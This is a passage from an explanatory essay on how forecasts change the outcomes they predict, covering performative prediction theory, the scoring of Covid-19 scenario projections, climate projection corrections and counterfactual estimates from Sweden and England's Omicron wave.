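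The 60% forecast is unstable as well. If the newspaper prints 65%, the chance of a run becomes about 66%, so a predictor that keeps revising its forecast to match events will drift up towards 90%. If it starts at 55%, it will drift down to 10% instead.

Purely self-defeating reactions don't have this problem, because the probability falls as the forecast rises, so the curve can cross the diagonal only once. Two different forecasts can both be correct only if, between them, the probability rises by an average of one percentage point for each point added to the forecast, which requires a strong self-fulfilling effect.

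In Palacio-Vera's model, the difference depends on the kind of people who react. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, the outcome settles, and a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can make a correct public one without knowing how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully trusts the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even when no correct private prediction was possible.

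### An epidemic whose public reads the forecast

Nicholas Record and Andrew Pershing simulated this feedback in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*. They started from a standard epidemic model that divides the population into susceptible people, infected people, and people who have recovered or died. New infections equal the contact rate times the number of susceptible people times the number of infected people. Infected people recover or die at a constant rate.

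Record and Pershing added an equation for the contact rate, which is usually fixed. In their version, it moves towards a target that falls as the threat grows. The target is the normal contact rate when there is no threat, and would be a fifth of that if the whole population were infected. Another parameter sets how quickly people adjust.

In one set of simulations, people responded to the current number of infections. If they adjusted quickly, the peak was about 8% lower than with no response. In another set, people responded to a forecast of the peak, and the actual peak fell by about 12%. The forecast helped more because it made people careful before infections had risen. It also gave them more time to adjust. When adjusting took about ten time units, reacting to current infections hardly changed the peak, but reacting to the forecast still achieved most of the possible reduction.

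At each moment, the forecast in this model gives the peak that would follow if the contact rate stayed the same, so it doesn't account for later reactions. The first forecast, that about 67% of the population will be infected at the same time, is therefore too high. People cut their contacts, the next forecast is lower, and they relax their precautions a little. If they react almost immediately, updating alone brings the forecast to a fixed point of about 59%, which is also the peak that then occurs.

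Record and Pershing then distorted the forecast, multiplying it by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. For a population that reacts almost at once, their equations give roughly these results:

| Forecast multiplied by | Peak that the public reads | Peak that occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 26% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 59% |
| 1.6 | 78% | 49% |

The exaggerated forecast is far less accurate than the undistorted one and leads to a smaller epidemic. The understated forecast is also inaccurate, and it removes nearly all the benefit of forecasting. If people adjust very slowly, errors in either direction make little difference.

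Record and Pershing ask whether an accurate forecast is better than a more dire one that produces a stronger response, and suggest treating accuracy as only one part of a forecast's performance. Their simulation can't answer this question because it assumes that more alarm always produces more caution, and it leaves out both the downsides of that caution and the trust a forecaster loses by exaggerating. The simulated disease is also extremely infectious, with each case initially infecting ten others, compared with 2.4 in Report 9, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

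### Retraining as a search for a fixed point

When a deployed machine-learning model becomes less accurate, its developers often retrain it on recent data. If the model's forecasts helped to produce those data, the retrained model's forecasts change the data again.

When a model publishes a single probability, retraining replaces the old forecast with how often the event happened after it. In the gradual example, a forecast of 90% leads to waves 45% of the time, so the model moves to 45%. The next values are 67.5%, 56.3% and 61.9%. Each forecast is half as far from 60% as the one before, so the forecasts converge on 60%. Under the lockdown rule, the model alternates between 100% and 0% forever. A continuous reaction can also keep retraining from converging if it is too strong. If the chance of a wave were 1 − F, a forecast of 50% would be correct, but a model that started at 90% would alternate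 between 90% and 10%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that appear after it is deployed, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if small changes to the model have small enough effects on the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards like a bowl. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

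A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected error when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate how this differs from a stable model with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If, for example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the stable forecast is 75%, which matches the resulting chance exactly and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. The optimal forecast is about 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, so the forecast is off by more than six points, but its expected score is slightly better, at 0.183, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable and this outweighs the error.

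Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model can get a low error either by learning the world as it is or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

Stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak and the error measure is well behaved, but otherwise they can be very far apart. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic constructed cases in which the only stable model performs worst of all.

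Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, dropped the requirement that reactions be continuous. He showed that a forecaster who may choose between forecasts at random can always be calibrated, however people react. In the lockdown example, the forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%. A wave follows every 50% forecast and no 50.1% forecast. If the forecasts are rounded to the nearest whole number, they are all 50% and waves occur half the time, so they are perfectly calibrated. But a reader who sees the decimal place can tell from each forecast whether a wave will follow.

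Perdomo acknowledges that this kind of calibration can be worth little. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. Random forecasts around 50% pass the calibration tests but explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their expected Brier score is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

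In practice, reactions to a prediction often jump. For example, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. A single stable model may not exist in such cases. If the reaction is continuous, a stable model does exist, but finding it can be computationally intractable when the reaction is strong. A stable random mixture of models always exists, and their new method finds one with far fewer deployments than earlier methods. The number of deployments grows with the logarithm of the desired precision, so each extra decimal place requires about the same number of further deployments. This matters to a large online platform that can collect plenty of data but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A stable mixture can still be uninformative,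 like the mixture of 50% and 50.1% under the lockdown rule, which is stable to within a tiny error.

### Forecasting each action separately

Boeken and colleagues avoid the lockdown paradox by changing the question. The forecaster gives one probability for each action: 0% if the government locks down, and 100% if it doesn't. The government can pick the action with the lower number, and both forecasts stay true whatever it picks. In symbols, with A for the action,

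P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

so once the action is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If the diagram of causes allows any other link between forecast and outcome once the action is known, then some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram has no correct conditional forecast. Particular cases may still have one. They also prove that even when a correct forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules don't generally reward forecasters for giving it.

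The condition can fail when the government acts on hidden information. Suppose half of all approaching waves are severe, and that under lockdown a severe wave overwhelms hospitals 40% of the time and a mild one 10% of the time. After an alarming forecast, the government always locks down, so hospitals are overwhelmed in 25% of lockdowns. After a reassuring forecast, it locks down only if its own confidential data show a severe wave, so hospitals are overwhelmed in 40% of lockdowns. The chance given a lockdown now depends on the forecast, even though the forecast influences only the government.

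The condition also fails if the public reacts to the forecast directly. People who read that a wave is almost certain without a lockdown may stay at home even if the government never orders one, so the no-lockdown forecast changes its own outcome. If people's reaction grows gradually as the forecast probability rises, some probability will still be correct. If they all cancel their plans once the forecast passes 50%, there may be no correct forecast.

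One remedy is to include the public's behaviour in the condition, for example by forecasting the chance of a wave given no lockdown and a 30% fall in social contacts. Boeken and colleagues' result allows for several conditions at once, but each added condition multiplies the number of branches, and only one branch happens. Another remedy, which Boeken and colleagues attribute to Bracher and colleagues' work on Covid-19, is to forecast only a short way ahead, before new public health measures can have much effect. This protects the forecast's accuracy but gives up the longer warning a government would need to prevent the wave.

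## How have conditional scenario projections been scored?

A government can ask for a separate projection for each course of action, but it will take at most one, so most of the projections can't be tested directly. Epidemic modellers have mostly dealt with this in two steps. They first compare each scenario's assumptions with what happened, for example the assumed vaccination rate with the actual rate. Then they score only the projections whose assumptions came close, using the same measures as for ordinary forecasts.

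If the hospital's predictor had also given a 20% chance for a month with the extra ward, only that forecast would be scored. The predictor would no longer lose points for its warning, but its 70% forecast for a month without the ward would go untested, as would Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths.

### Scoring a range of numbers

Epidemic projections usually come as ranges. A 95% interval should contain the eventual number 95% of the time, and coverage is the share of intervals that contain it. Like other calibration checks, coverage isn't enough by itself, because a modeller could reach exactly 95% by publishing 19 very wide intervals for every one that was bound to miss.

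The weighted interval score (WIS) also penalises width. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the observed number with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (how far the observed number falls outside the interval).

A miss adds 40 points per unit to the score for a 95% interval, but only 4 points per unit for a 50% interval, which should miss half the time. The WIS, which is lower for better projections, is the sum of the interval scores, each multiplied by α/2, plus half the distance between the median projection and the observed number, all divided by the number of intervals plus one half.

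Suppose two models project a hospital's weekly admissions, and both have a median of 100. The cautious model's 50% interval is 80 to 120 and its 95% interval is 40 to 200. The confident model's intervals are 95 to 105 and 85 to 115. If 150 patients arrive, the cautious model's 50% interval scores 40 + 4 × 30 = 160. Its 95% interval also scores 160, all of it for width. The WIS is then

(0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 160 + 0.025 × 160) / 2.5 = 27.6.

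| Patients who arrive | WIS of the cautious model | WIS of the confident model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 27.6 | 43.3 |

The confident model scores better if its median is right and worse if it isn't. If a model projected only the single number 100 and 150 patients arrived, it would score 50, its absolute error. The WIS is a proper scoring rule, on the usual condition that the projection can't affect the outcome. Because big outbreaks produce big scores, researchers often report a relative WIS, which for two models is the ratio of their average scores.

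### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) applied the two-step method to one of the largest collections of epidemic projections. The Hub is a collaboration of modelling teams that began in December 2020, and many of the evaluators had helped to produce the work they were judging. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the Hub completed 16 rounds of projections and published 14. One unpublished round was for practice, and the Omicron variant made the other obsolete before its release.

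In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the country and its states, between 12 and 52 weeks ahead. In every round after the first, the organisers built four scenarios by combining a low and a high level of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant. The Hub then combined the teams' projections into an ensemble by averaging the probabilities their models gave to each outcome, leaving out the highest and lowest. With this method, the ensemble's range is wider when the models disagree.

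The two levels on each axis were usually meant to bracket the actual value, as vaccine uptake levels of 70% and 80% would bracket an actual uptake of 75%. Howerton and colleagues could check 19 of the 28 axes in the 14 public rounds, and the scenarios bracketed the actual value on 14 of those 19. The other five all concerned vaccine uptake, which both levels underestimated in one round and overestimated in another. The scenarios succeeded on every checkable axis for variants or immunity, but that test was looser because it compared the assumptions with published estimates that themselves varied.

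Even assumptions that were good at first became outdated. In half of the public rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. The organisers also needed about five weeks to publish projections after finalising the scenarios.

For the second step, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unforeseen variant had passed 50% of US infections. For the remaining weeks, they kept as plausible the scenario whose assumptions came closest to reality, or two scenarios if they couldn't choose between them. This left 292 weeks, counting each round separately, and 173 of them had two plausible scenarios. They kept about 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

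| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of the median single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to a naive model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble was overconfident, but much less so than a typical single model. In 42 comparisons (14 rounds with three kinds of outcome each), the ensemble ranked first in 19 and in the top three in 39.

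The naive model assumed that numbers would stay at their current level for the whole period. The ensemble beat it comfortably on average, but not in every round. For cases, the ensemble's WIS relative to the naive model ranged from 0.14 in the best round to 3.33 in the worst, when the naive model scored far better.

The four-week forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a separate collaboration that has combined short-term forecasts since April 2020. Howerton and colleagues compared the projection for each week with the forecast the Hub had made four weeks before that week. The forecasts scored clearly better, but they usually had newer data, and a forecast made in July would have come too late for someone planning in March for August. They are also a modest standard for cases and admissions, because the Hub's team had flagged its four-week forecasts of both as unreliable.

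A projection can be useful for planning even if its numbers are off, as long as it gets the direction of change right. Howerton and colleagues therefore classified every week in every state as rising, flat or falling, with thresholds that put about a third of the observations in each group. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time, the same as the four-week forecasts and better than the 33% expected from random guessing. But in the weeks when numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning, the ensemble projected a rise only 24% of the time.

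The way the Hub combined models probably explains some of this. If every model projects a wave but they disagree about its date, the median of the combined projection can stay flat. Reading the trend from the 95th percentile instead would have caught 46% of the rises, but a smaller share of the projected rises would have been real (38%, compared with 45% for the median).

The projections performed worst in the Delta wave of summer 2021, even though Delta's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios assumed. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people changing their behaviour during the lull in early summer. The projections did much better in the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable.

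### Right for the wrong reason

The projections for plausible weeks should have scored best if the models were good and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 comparisons. In the rest, scores were better for less realistic scenarios or when the evaluators included the weeks after an unforeseen variant took over. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

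Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, show how this can happen. They divide the gap between a projection and the observed outcome into two parts:

projection − observed outcome = (projection − outcome if the scenario had happened) + (outcome if the scenario had happened − observed outcome).

The first part is the model's own error, and the second exists because the scenario didn't happen. The two can cancel. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if half the population is vaccinated, but only 40% get vaccinated and 10,000 people are admitted. If vaccination had reached 50%, there would have been only 7,000 admissions. The model's projection for its scenario was therefore 3,000 too high, but it matched the outcome because the shortfall in vaccination added 3,000 admissions.

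Howerton and Lessler simulated epidemics in 50 places to see how much this matters, because in a simulation they could calculate what would have happened under every scenario. The modelled scenarios had 30% and 50% of people vaccinated, and the true figure in each place was in between. They scored each place's projection for whichever scenario was nearer to the true figure. Although that scenario was never more than ten percentage points from the truth, the estimates of model error were systematically biased, and the bias grew with the gap between the scenario and the truth. A stricter definition of a "plausible" scenario would reduce the bias but might leave no projections to score. Howerton and Lessler recommend this method only as a last resort, and prefer to estimate what each scenario would have produced.

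Errors of this kind also cancelled in England, where modellers at the University of Warwick helped the government plan its exit from the early 2021 lockdown. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) reports that hospital admissions up to September 2021 generally stayed within the Warwick model's 95% intervals, although the first projections, from February, rested on at least four wrong assumptions. They were too low because they left out the Delta variant, which nobody could have included at the time, and assumed a faster vaccine rollout than the country achieved. They were too high because they underestimated how well the vaccines worked and how careful people would remain after restrictions ended.

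Keeling and colleagues asked whether their projections had been close enough to be useful for policy. They decided against a formal statistical score because they argued that no projection can account for unknowable changes in behaviour, treatment and variants. Their question is reasonable, but it leaves the modellers to decide what counts as close enough when they review their own work.

### The assumptions about behaviour

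Three of the Hub's rounds in the first half of 2021 had an axis for distancing and similar measures. Howerton and colleagues couldn't check that axis in any of the three rounds. They had data on people's movements and on government policy, but no good source showed compliance with the measures, or their effect, in the detail that the scenarios specified. When they couldn't check an axis, they treated both of its levels as realistic.

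The lack of data on people's contacts is the most serious gap in the evaluation for projections that people react to, because much of the reaction consists of distancing. If a scenario assumes that people will cut their contacts by 30% and they cut them by 50% after seeing the news, the projection will be too high. An evaluator who can't measure contacts will count the difference as the model's error. The evaluators could check vaccine uptake, which is easier to measure because clinics record doses.

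Keeling and colleagues filled this gap by inferring behaviour from the course of the epidemic. Their model includes a number for "precautionary behaviour", meaning everything people do to reduce transmission, whether or not the law requires it. They set it to whatever level made the model match the data. By this measure, people became more careful in June 2021 because of worries about Delta, much less careful during the European football championship, and more careful again when large numbers of them received phone app alerts telling them to isolate. The early projections had "naively assumed" that behaviour would follow the legal restrictions.

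An estimate made this way can't serve as an independent check on the scenario, because it can include the effects of other errors in the model. If the vaccines worked better than the model assumed, for example, the public would appear more cautious than it was. Keeling and colleagues compared their estimates with Google's data on people's movements. The two matched closely for workplaces and stations in London, but less well in the north-west of England.

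### The wrong comparison for a decision

The two-step method also gives projections an advantage over forecasts. A forecaster has to commit to an answer without knowing whether vaccine uptake will be high or low. The Hub answered for both cases, and the evaluators later chose the answer whose assumptions best matched actual uptake. Howerton and colleagues admit that this could "tip the scales". The advantage is smaller than it might have been if they had chosen the most accurate projection. It would be fairer to ask the projectors to give each scenario a probability in advance, and to score the weighted average as a forecast.

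A bigger problem for decision-makers is that the evaluation didn't score the difference between scenarios. The Hub's projections directly informed the American decision in 2022 to recommend updated Covid-19 boosters for a wide range of ages. That decision depended on how many admissions the boosters would prevent, which is a comparison of two scenarios. Here is an invented case with two models:

| | Admissions with boosters | Admissions without | Prevented by boosters |
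| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Model 1 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Model 2 | 15,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

If the booster campaign goes ahead, Model 1's projection is exactly right and Model 2's is 50% too high. But Model 2 correctly estimated the boosters' benefit, while Model 1 underestimated it by a factor of five. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between scenarios is what matters for a decision about an intervention, and that they did not try to assess it in their analysis.

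### Correcting the assumptions afterwards

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because a projection of global warming depends on both physics and future emissions. A model with perfect physics will still be wrong if emissions differ from those assumed in the projection. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, argues for judging the physics and the emissions assumptions separately, because emissions depend on how societies behave.

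Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this by correcting old projections instead of selecting the ones whose assumptions came true. The correction uses forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other influences, in watts per square metre. For each projection they calculated

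implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They then compared the result with the same ratio for the real world. Suppose a model projected 0.8°C of warming from 1.6 units of forcing, and the world warmed by 0.6°C from 1.2 units. The projected warming was a third too high, but both ratios give 1.85°C, so the physics was right and the assumed emissions were wrong.

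The main analysis covered 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten were consistent with the observed warming before the correction, and 14 were after it. Five that had failed now passed, and one that had passed now failed. That one, from 1970, projected too much warming per unit of forcing, but it also had too little forcing because it included only carbon dioxide. These two errors cancelled, so its uncorrected projection matched the observed warming.

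Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The correction left the average score unchanged at 0.69. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. This is a fairly lenient standard, because large uncertainties make a projection more likely to pass.

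The best-known example is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have often cited it as a failure. But the scenario also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it actually did. After adjusting for this by simple division, the projection still overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 20%, which is within the range of uncertainty.

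This works because warming is roughly proportional to forcing as long as forcing changes slowly. It fails for another of the 1988 scenarios, which assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, when the oceans would still have been warming in response to earlier increases. The correction made that projection look worse. RealClimate adds that different kinds of forcing can have different effects, and that scientists are still unsure how large the actual forcing was, mainly because of airborne particles.

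Epidemic projections are harder to correct than climate projections for three reasons. The first is exponential growth. In a climate model, forcing that is 20% too high gives roughly 20% too much warming, so an evaluator can divide out the error. In an epidemic, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the number of cases, as in the Ebola example, and there is no fixed ratio to divide by. The evaluator has to rerun the model with the true conditions. Howerton and colleagues suggest doing this, but Howerton and Lessler warn that modellers may be tempted to use what they have learned since the original projection.

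The second difficulty is measurement. Climate scientists can express the effects of many gases in a single unit and estimate the total from observations, but nobody has an equally good record of who met whom during a pandemic. The third difficulty is feedback. When infections rise, people cut their contacts within days or weeks, so the outcome quickly changes the condition the evaluator is trying to hold fixed. Global warming had a much weaker and slower effect on emissions over the decades in the study.

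### Scenario evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Darabi, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic*, compared 27 scenarios from Sweden's Public Health Agency, where several of them work, with the cases that followed. They did not try to separate errors in the model from errors in its assumptions. The agency had published each scenario as a single line without a range, so the researchers couldn't use the WIS. Instead, they built a score from the timing of the peak, the total number of cases, and the rates of growth and decline. They set the score's threshold using six scenarios that they judged by eye to be similar to the real curve. Nine of the 27 scenarios passed, and 7 of the 11 rounds included at least one of these.

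Darabi and colleagues didn't score the assumptions, so a scenario could pass even if the conditions it described never occurred. A round with three scenarios also has three chances to produce a match. The 7 out of 11 therefore suggests that the agency's range of scenarios was often wide enough to include something like the real epidemic, but it can't show that the model's projections were accurate for the conditions that occurred.

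A scenario's score can also depend on what is compared. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* covers four scenarios for Norwegian children under six after the pandemic. The "business as usual" scenario had a peak of 915 monthly admissions in January 2022, whereas the real peak was 1,810 in November 2021. Another scenario had 1,763 admissions in January, which was close to the height of the real peak but nearly five times the 359 admissions that actually occurred that month. Similarly, Bi, Bandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, found that their scenarios had captured the combined peak of the three diseases but missed the multiple waves of Covid-19.

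One way language models are now used in this work is to build the simulators. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that does this. Its developers tested the scenarios by changing assumptions about vaccination and immunity and checking that infections, admissions and deaths responded sensibly. This can catch a broken model, but it doesn't score the projections, since a simulator could respond in the right direction and still get the size of every effect wrong.

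To address the missing information about behaviour, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, gave a language model the restrictions in force, the state of the epidemic, and diaries in which French people had recorded their contacts before the pandemic. The language model predicted which contacts each person would keep. An epidemic model used these predictions to project hospital admissions for the next week, and the projected admissions were fed back to the language model for another round of predictions.

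They tested the system on France's second wave in autumn 2020, once as a forecast and once as a projection. In the forecasting test, the system had no information about future policy changes and assumed that current rules would continue. Its average WIS was lower than those of the alternatives, at 1,298 compared with 2,443 for a version based on data about people's movements. Its largest errors came just before the second national lockdown, when it projected too many contacts because it did not account for the coming lockdown.

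In the projection test, Mao and colleagues gave the language model the policies that France went on to adopt, but no later hospital data. The average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead, and the 95% intervals contained the true number 96% of the time. Because the policies were the real ones, the test avoids the problem of judging a scenario that was only nearly right, at least on policy. But the model might have learned about the French epidemic in training. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease, and got similar results when they removed further clues, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out prior knowledge of the epidemic.

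They also used the system to compare policies that France didn't choose. It projected that hospital admissions over the following four weeks would have been 46% higher if France had kept its late-October measures instead of locking down. Mao and colleagues note that the system's good results for the policy France adopted don't show that this figure is accurate.

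## How can the outcome that never happened be estimated?

Nobody can observe Britain in 2020 with no response to the virus, or France that autumn without a second lockdown. But there are indirect ways to study an unrealised branch. Researchers can look at a place where the government declined to act, fit a model to the past and switch the measures off, or run the original projection model again with the conditions that really occurred. (When a decision covers many similar cases, such as hospital patients, they can also randomise it, but nobody has done that with national lockdowns.)

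### Sweden kept its policy

In April 2020, researchers adapted the Imperial model behind Report 9 to Sweden, which had not locked down. They projected 96,000 deaths by 1 July without a quick lockdown and 40,000 with one, as Olofsson (2025) recounts in *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*. Sweden kept its policy and had recorded 5,689 deaths at the start of July.

This is a better test than Report 9's 510,000 ever had, because the 96,000 scenario described rules that were already in force and broadly stayed in force. In the simulation, high schools and universities were closed, people over 70 cut their contacts at work and in the community by 75%, and nine in ten people with symptoms stayed at home. Everyone else carried on as before. (One passage of the original preprint attaches the 96,000 to no mitigation at all, and credits the official measures with a reduction of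 about 15%.)

People in Sweden isolated themselves more than the simulation had assumed. Two of the modellers, Peter Kasson and Lynn Kamerlin, soon published a second analysis that took this into account, described in *Lack of COVID-19 Lockdown Increased Deaths in Sweden, Analysis Concludes* (Barney, 2020). Their models estimated that Sweden would need 40 times the number of intensive-care beds available before the pandemic under the official rules alone, but five times with voluntary self-isolation included. So people can respond strongly even without a lockdown.

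To explain why the 96,000 projected deaths didn't occur, that response would have had to prevent 94% of them, on top of whatever the modelled rules prevented. This is hard to believe, because Swedes would have had to be far more careful without orders than the simulated population was under lockdown. The lockdown scenario assumed closed schools, closed non-essential businesses and a 75% cut in community contacts with 90% compliance, and it still projected seven times the recorded deaths.

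More likely, the model overestimated how many people would be infected early on. It implied that half of those who could catch the virus would have caught it by 20 to 27 April, so a lockdown beginning on 10 April came too late for many of them. Evidence from Stockholm, the centre of the outbreak, pointed to a much smaller epidemic. Olofsson reports that a survey of 707 residents around the start of April found 18 infected, and that in May a hospital found signs of current or past infection in 15% of tests on its staff. To their credit, the modellers had written that the value of their predictions "should become much clearer over the next two weeks".

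Sweden had recorded 15,883 deaths when it lifted its last restrictions in February 2022. Scaled up to Britain's population, that is about 100,000, which is fewer than the United Kingdom recorded and a fifth of Report 9's 510,000. But Report 9 assumed normal behaviour and no vaccine for that figure, while Swedes changed their behaviour and had a vaccine. Sweden's experience is therefore better evidence about light rules combined with voluntary caution than about the scenario in Report 9.

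The result also depends on the country chosen for comparison. By 15 May 2020, Sweden had 35 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 9.3 in Denmark, 5.2 in Finland and 4.7 in Norway. Those three countries had stricter rules, but so did Britain and Spain, which did worse than Sweden. Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues (2023), the officials who ran the Swedish response, argue in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden* that recommendations achieved about as much as legal measures did in comparable countries, but that depends heavily on which countries count as comparable. For example, about two in five Swedish households consist of one person, which may slow an epidemic whatever the government does.

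### England's Omicron wave without new restrictions

A country can also serve as its own comparison if it doesn't act on a later warning. On 8 December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading quickly in England, the government introduced "Plan B", which meant working from home where possible, masks in most indoor public places, and Covid passes for some venues. It ordered no further restrictions, although its advisers' scenarios without them generally peaked at 3,000 or more hospital admissions a day (UK government, 2021).

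*Why Sage got Omicron wrong* (2022), a Spectator Australia article on the UK government's scientific advisory group (Sage), compared the scenarios with the figures for late January, when deaths were supposed to peak. The scenarios had 600 to 6,000 deaths a day, and England reported 262 on the Saturday. For admissions, Simmons, a critic of the advisers, compared 1,698 on one day with projected peaks of 3,000 to 10,000. These single-day counts make the gap look somewhat larger than it was, because admissions had already begun to fall.

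Keeling and Dyson (2024), two of the Warwick modellers, examined the miss in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*. One of Warwick's December scenarios assumed roughly Plan B and an Omicron variant half as likely as Delta to put an infected person in hospital. Both assumptions look right in hindsight, since the government kept Plan B and Omicron's severity relative to Delta was later estimated at 49%. Yet admissions in this scenario peaked at 13,600 a day (range 9,300 to 21,300). In the scenario with the strictest lockdown, they peaked at about 1,850 a day, which was much closer to the actual peak, even though there was no lockdown.

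Keeling and Dyson think a change in behaviour was arguably the most important reason. Omicron's daily growth rate had been about 0.4 higher than Delta's, but around 13 December the difference dropped to about 0.2 in all seven regions of England. Their fitted model suggests that behaviour reduced transmission during December from about 65% of its pre-pandemic level to about 35%. That is well below the 68% assumed in the Plan B scenario and close to the 38% assumed in a scenario with a short lockdown, although the government did not order a lockdown.

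The data don't show why. Plan B, extra testing before family visits, school holidays, quieter workplaces and greater awareness of the risk could all have contributed. If greater awareness did contribute, the alarming projections may have helped prevent the outcome they described.

Other causes of the miss had nothing to do with how people reacted. Omicron infections were somewhat shorter than Delta infections, so the same early growth led to a smaller wave. People's response doesn't excuse that error, although nobody could have measured the length of Omicron infections reliably in early December. The rise in booster vaccinations, from about 286,000 a day in November to a peak of more than 850,000 in December, was more clearly a response.

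The modellers had also covered a wide range of possibilities. SPI-M-O (2021), the government's modelling committee, described Warwick scenarios that combined four levels of severity with three levels of restrictions. At least one of the twelve was likely to be close to the outcome, and as Keeling and Dyson acknowledge, the difficulty was choosing between them. Early data can help with that choice. In January, the University of Warwick (2022) used a grey background to mark the scenarios that recent admissions already contradicted, including one with a peak above 10,000 a day.

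England's winter outcomes tested the scenarios that assumed no new rules, but they couldn't show how much the rules the government rejected would have helped. Modelling published by the UK government projected that restrictions like those of spring 2021, in place from 28 December to 28 March, would reduce deaths by 39% (range 24% to 54%). A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had projected that similar restrictions would reduce admissions by only about 10%. Because the government didn't impose the restrictions, the outcomes can't show which projection was closer.

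### Reconstructing a past without measures

If no country went without the measures, researchers can fit a model to what happened and rerun it without them. In the best-known example, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London inferred infections in 11 countries from recorded deaths. They estimated that official measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May.

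The Imperial team's model allowed transmission to change only when a government introduced a measure. To estimate deaths without measures, the team kept transmission at its starting level, which assumes that people would not have become more careful as deaths rose. Sweden was one of the 11 countries, and because transmission fell there without a lockdown, the model could attribute the fall only to milder measures. Olofsson notes that a group of Swedish epidemiologists and modellers criticised the team for relying on an overly flexible model and drawing conclusions that went beyond the data.

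The assumption matters so much because recorded deaths reflect the combined effect of rules and caution. Suppose each infected person initially infects three others, and this number falls to 0.9 after a lockdown. Here are two explanations that fit the deaths equally well:

| Explanation of the fall | People infected by each case without the rules | New infections in the sixth round, starting from one case |
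| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules did all of it | 3 | 729 |
| The rules halved transmission, and voluntary caution cut the rest by 40% | 1.8 | 34 |

The two explanations give the same account of the past, but their estimates of the outcome that never happened differ by a factor of 21. Even the second estimate is probably too high, because people would have become more careful as infections rose.

The estimate of 3.1 million averted deaths can't confirm that Report 9 was right about the danger, because both estimates rest on the disputed assumption that people would have gone on mixing as usual without government measures. Surveys of people's contacts in the days before a lockdown would be more independent evidence.

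### The dispute over Canada's 800,000 deaths

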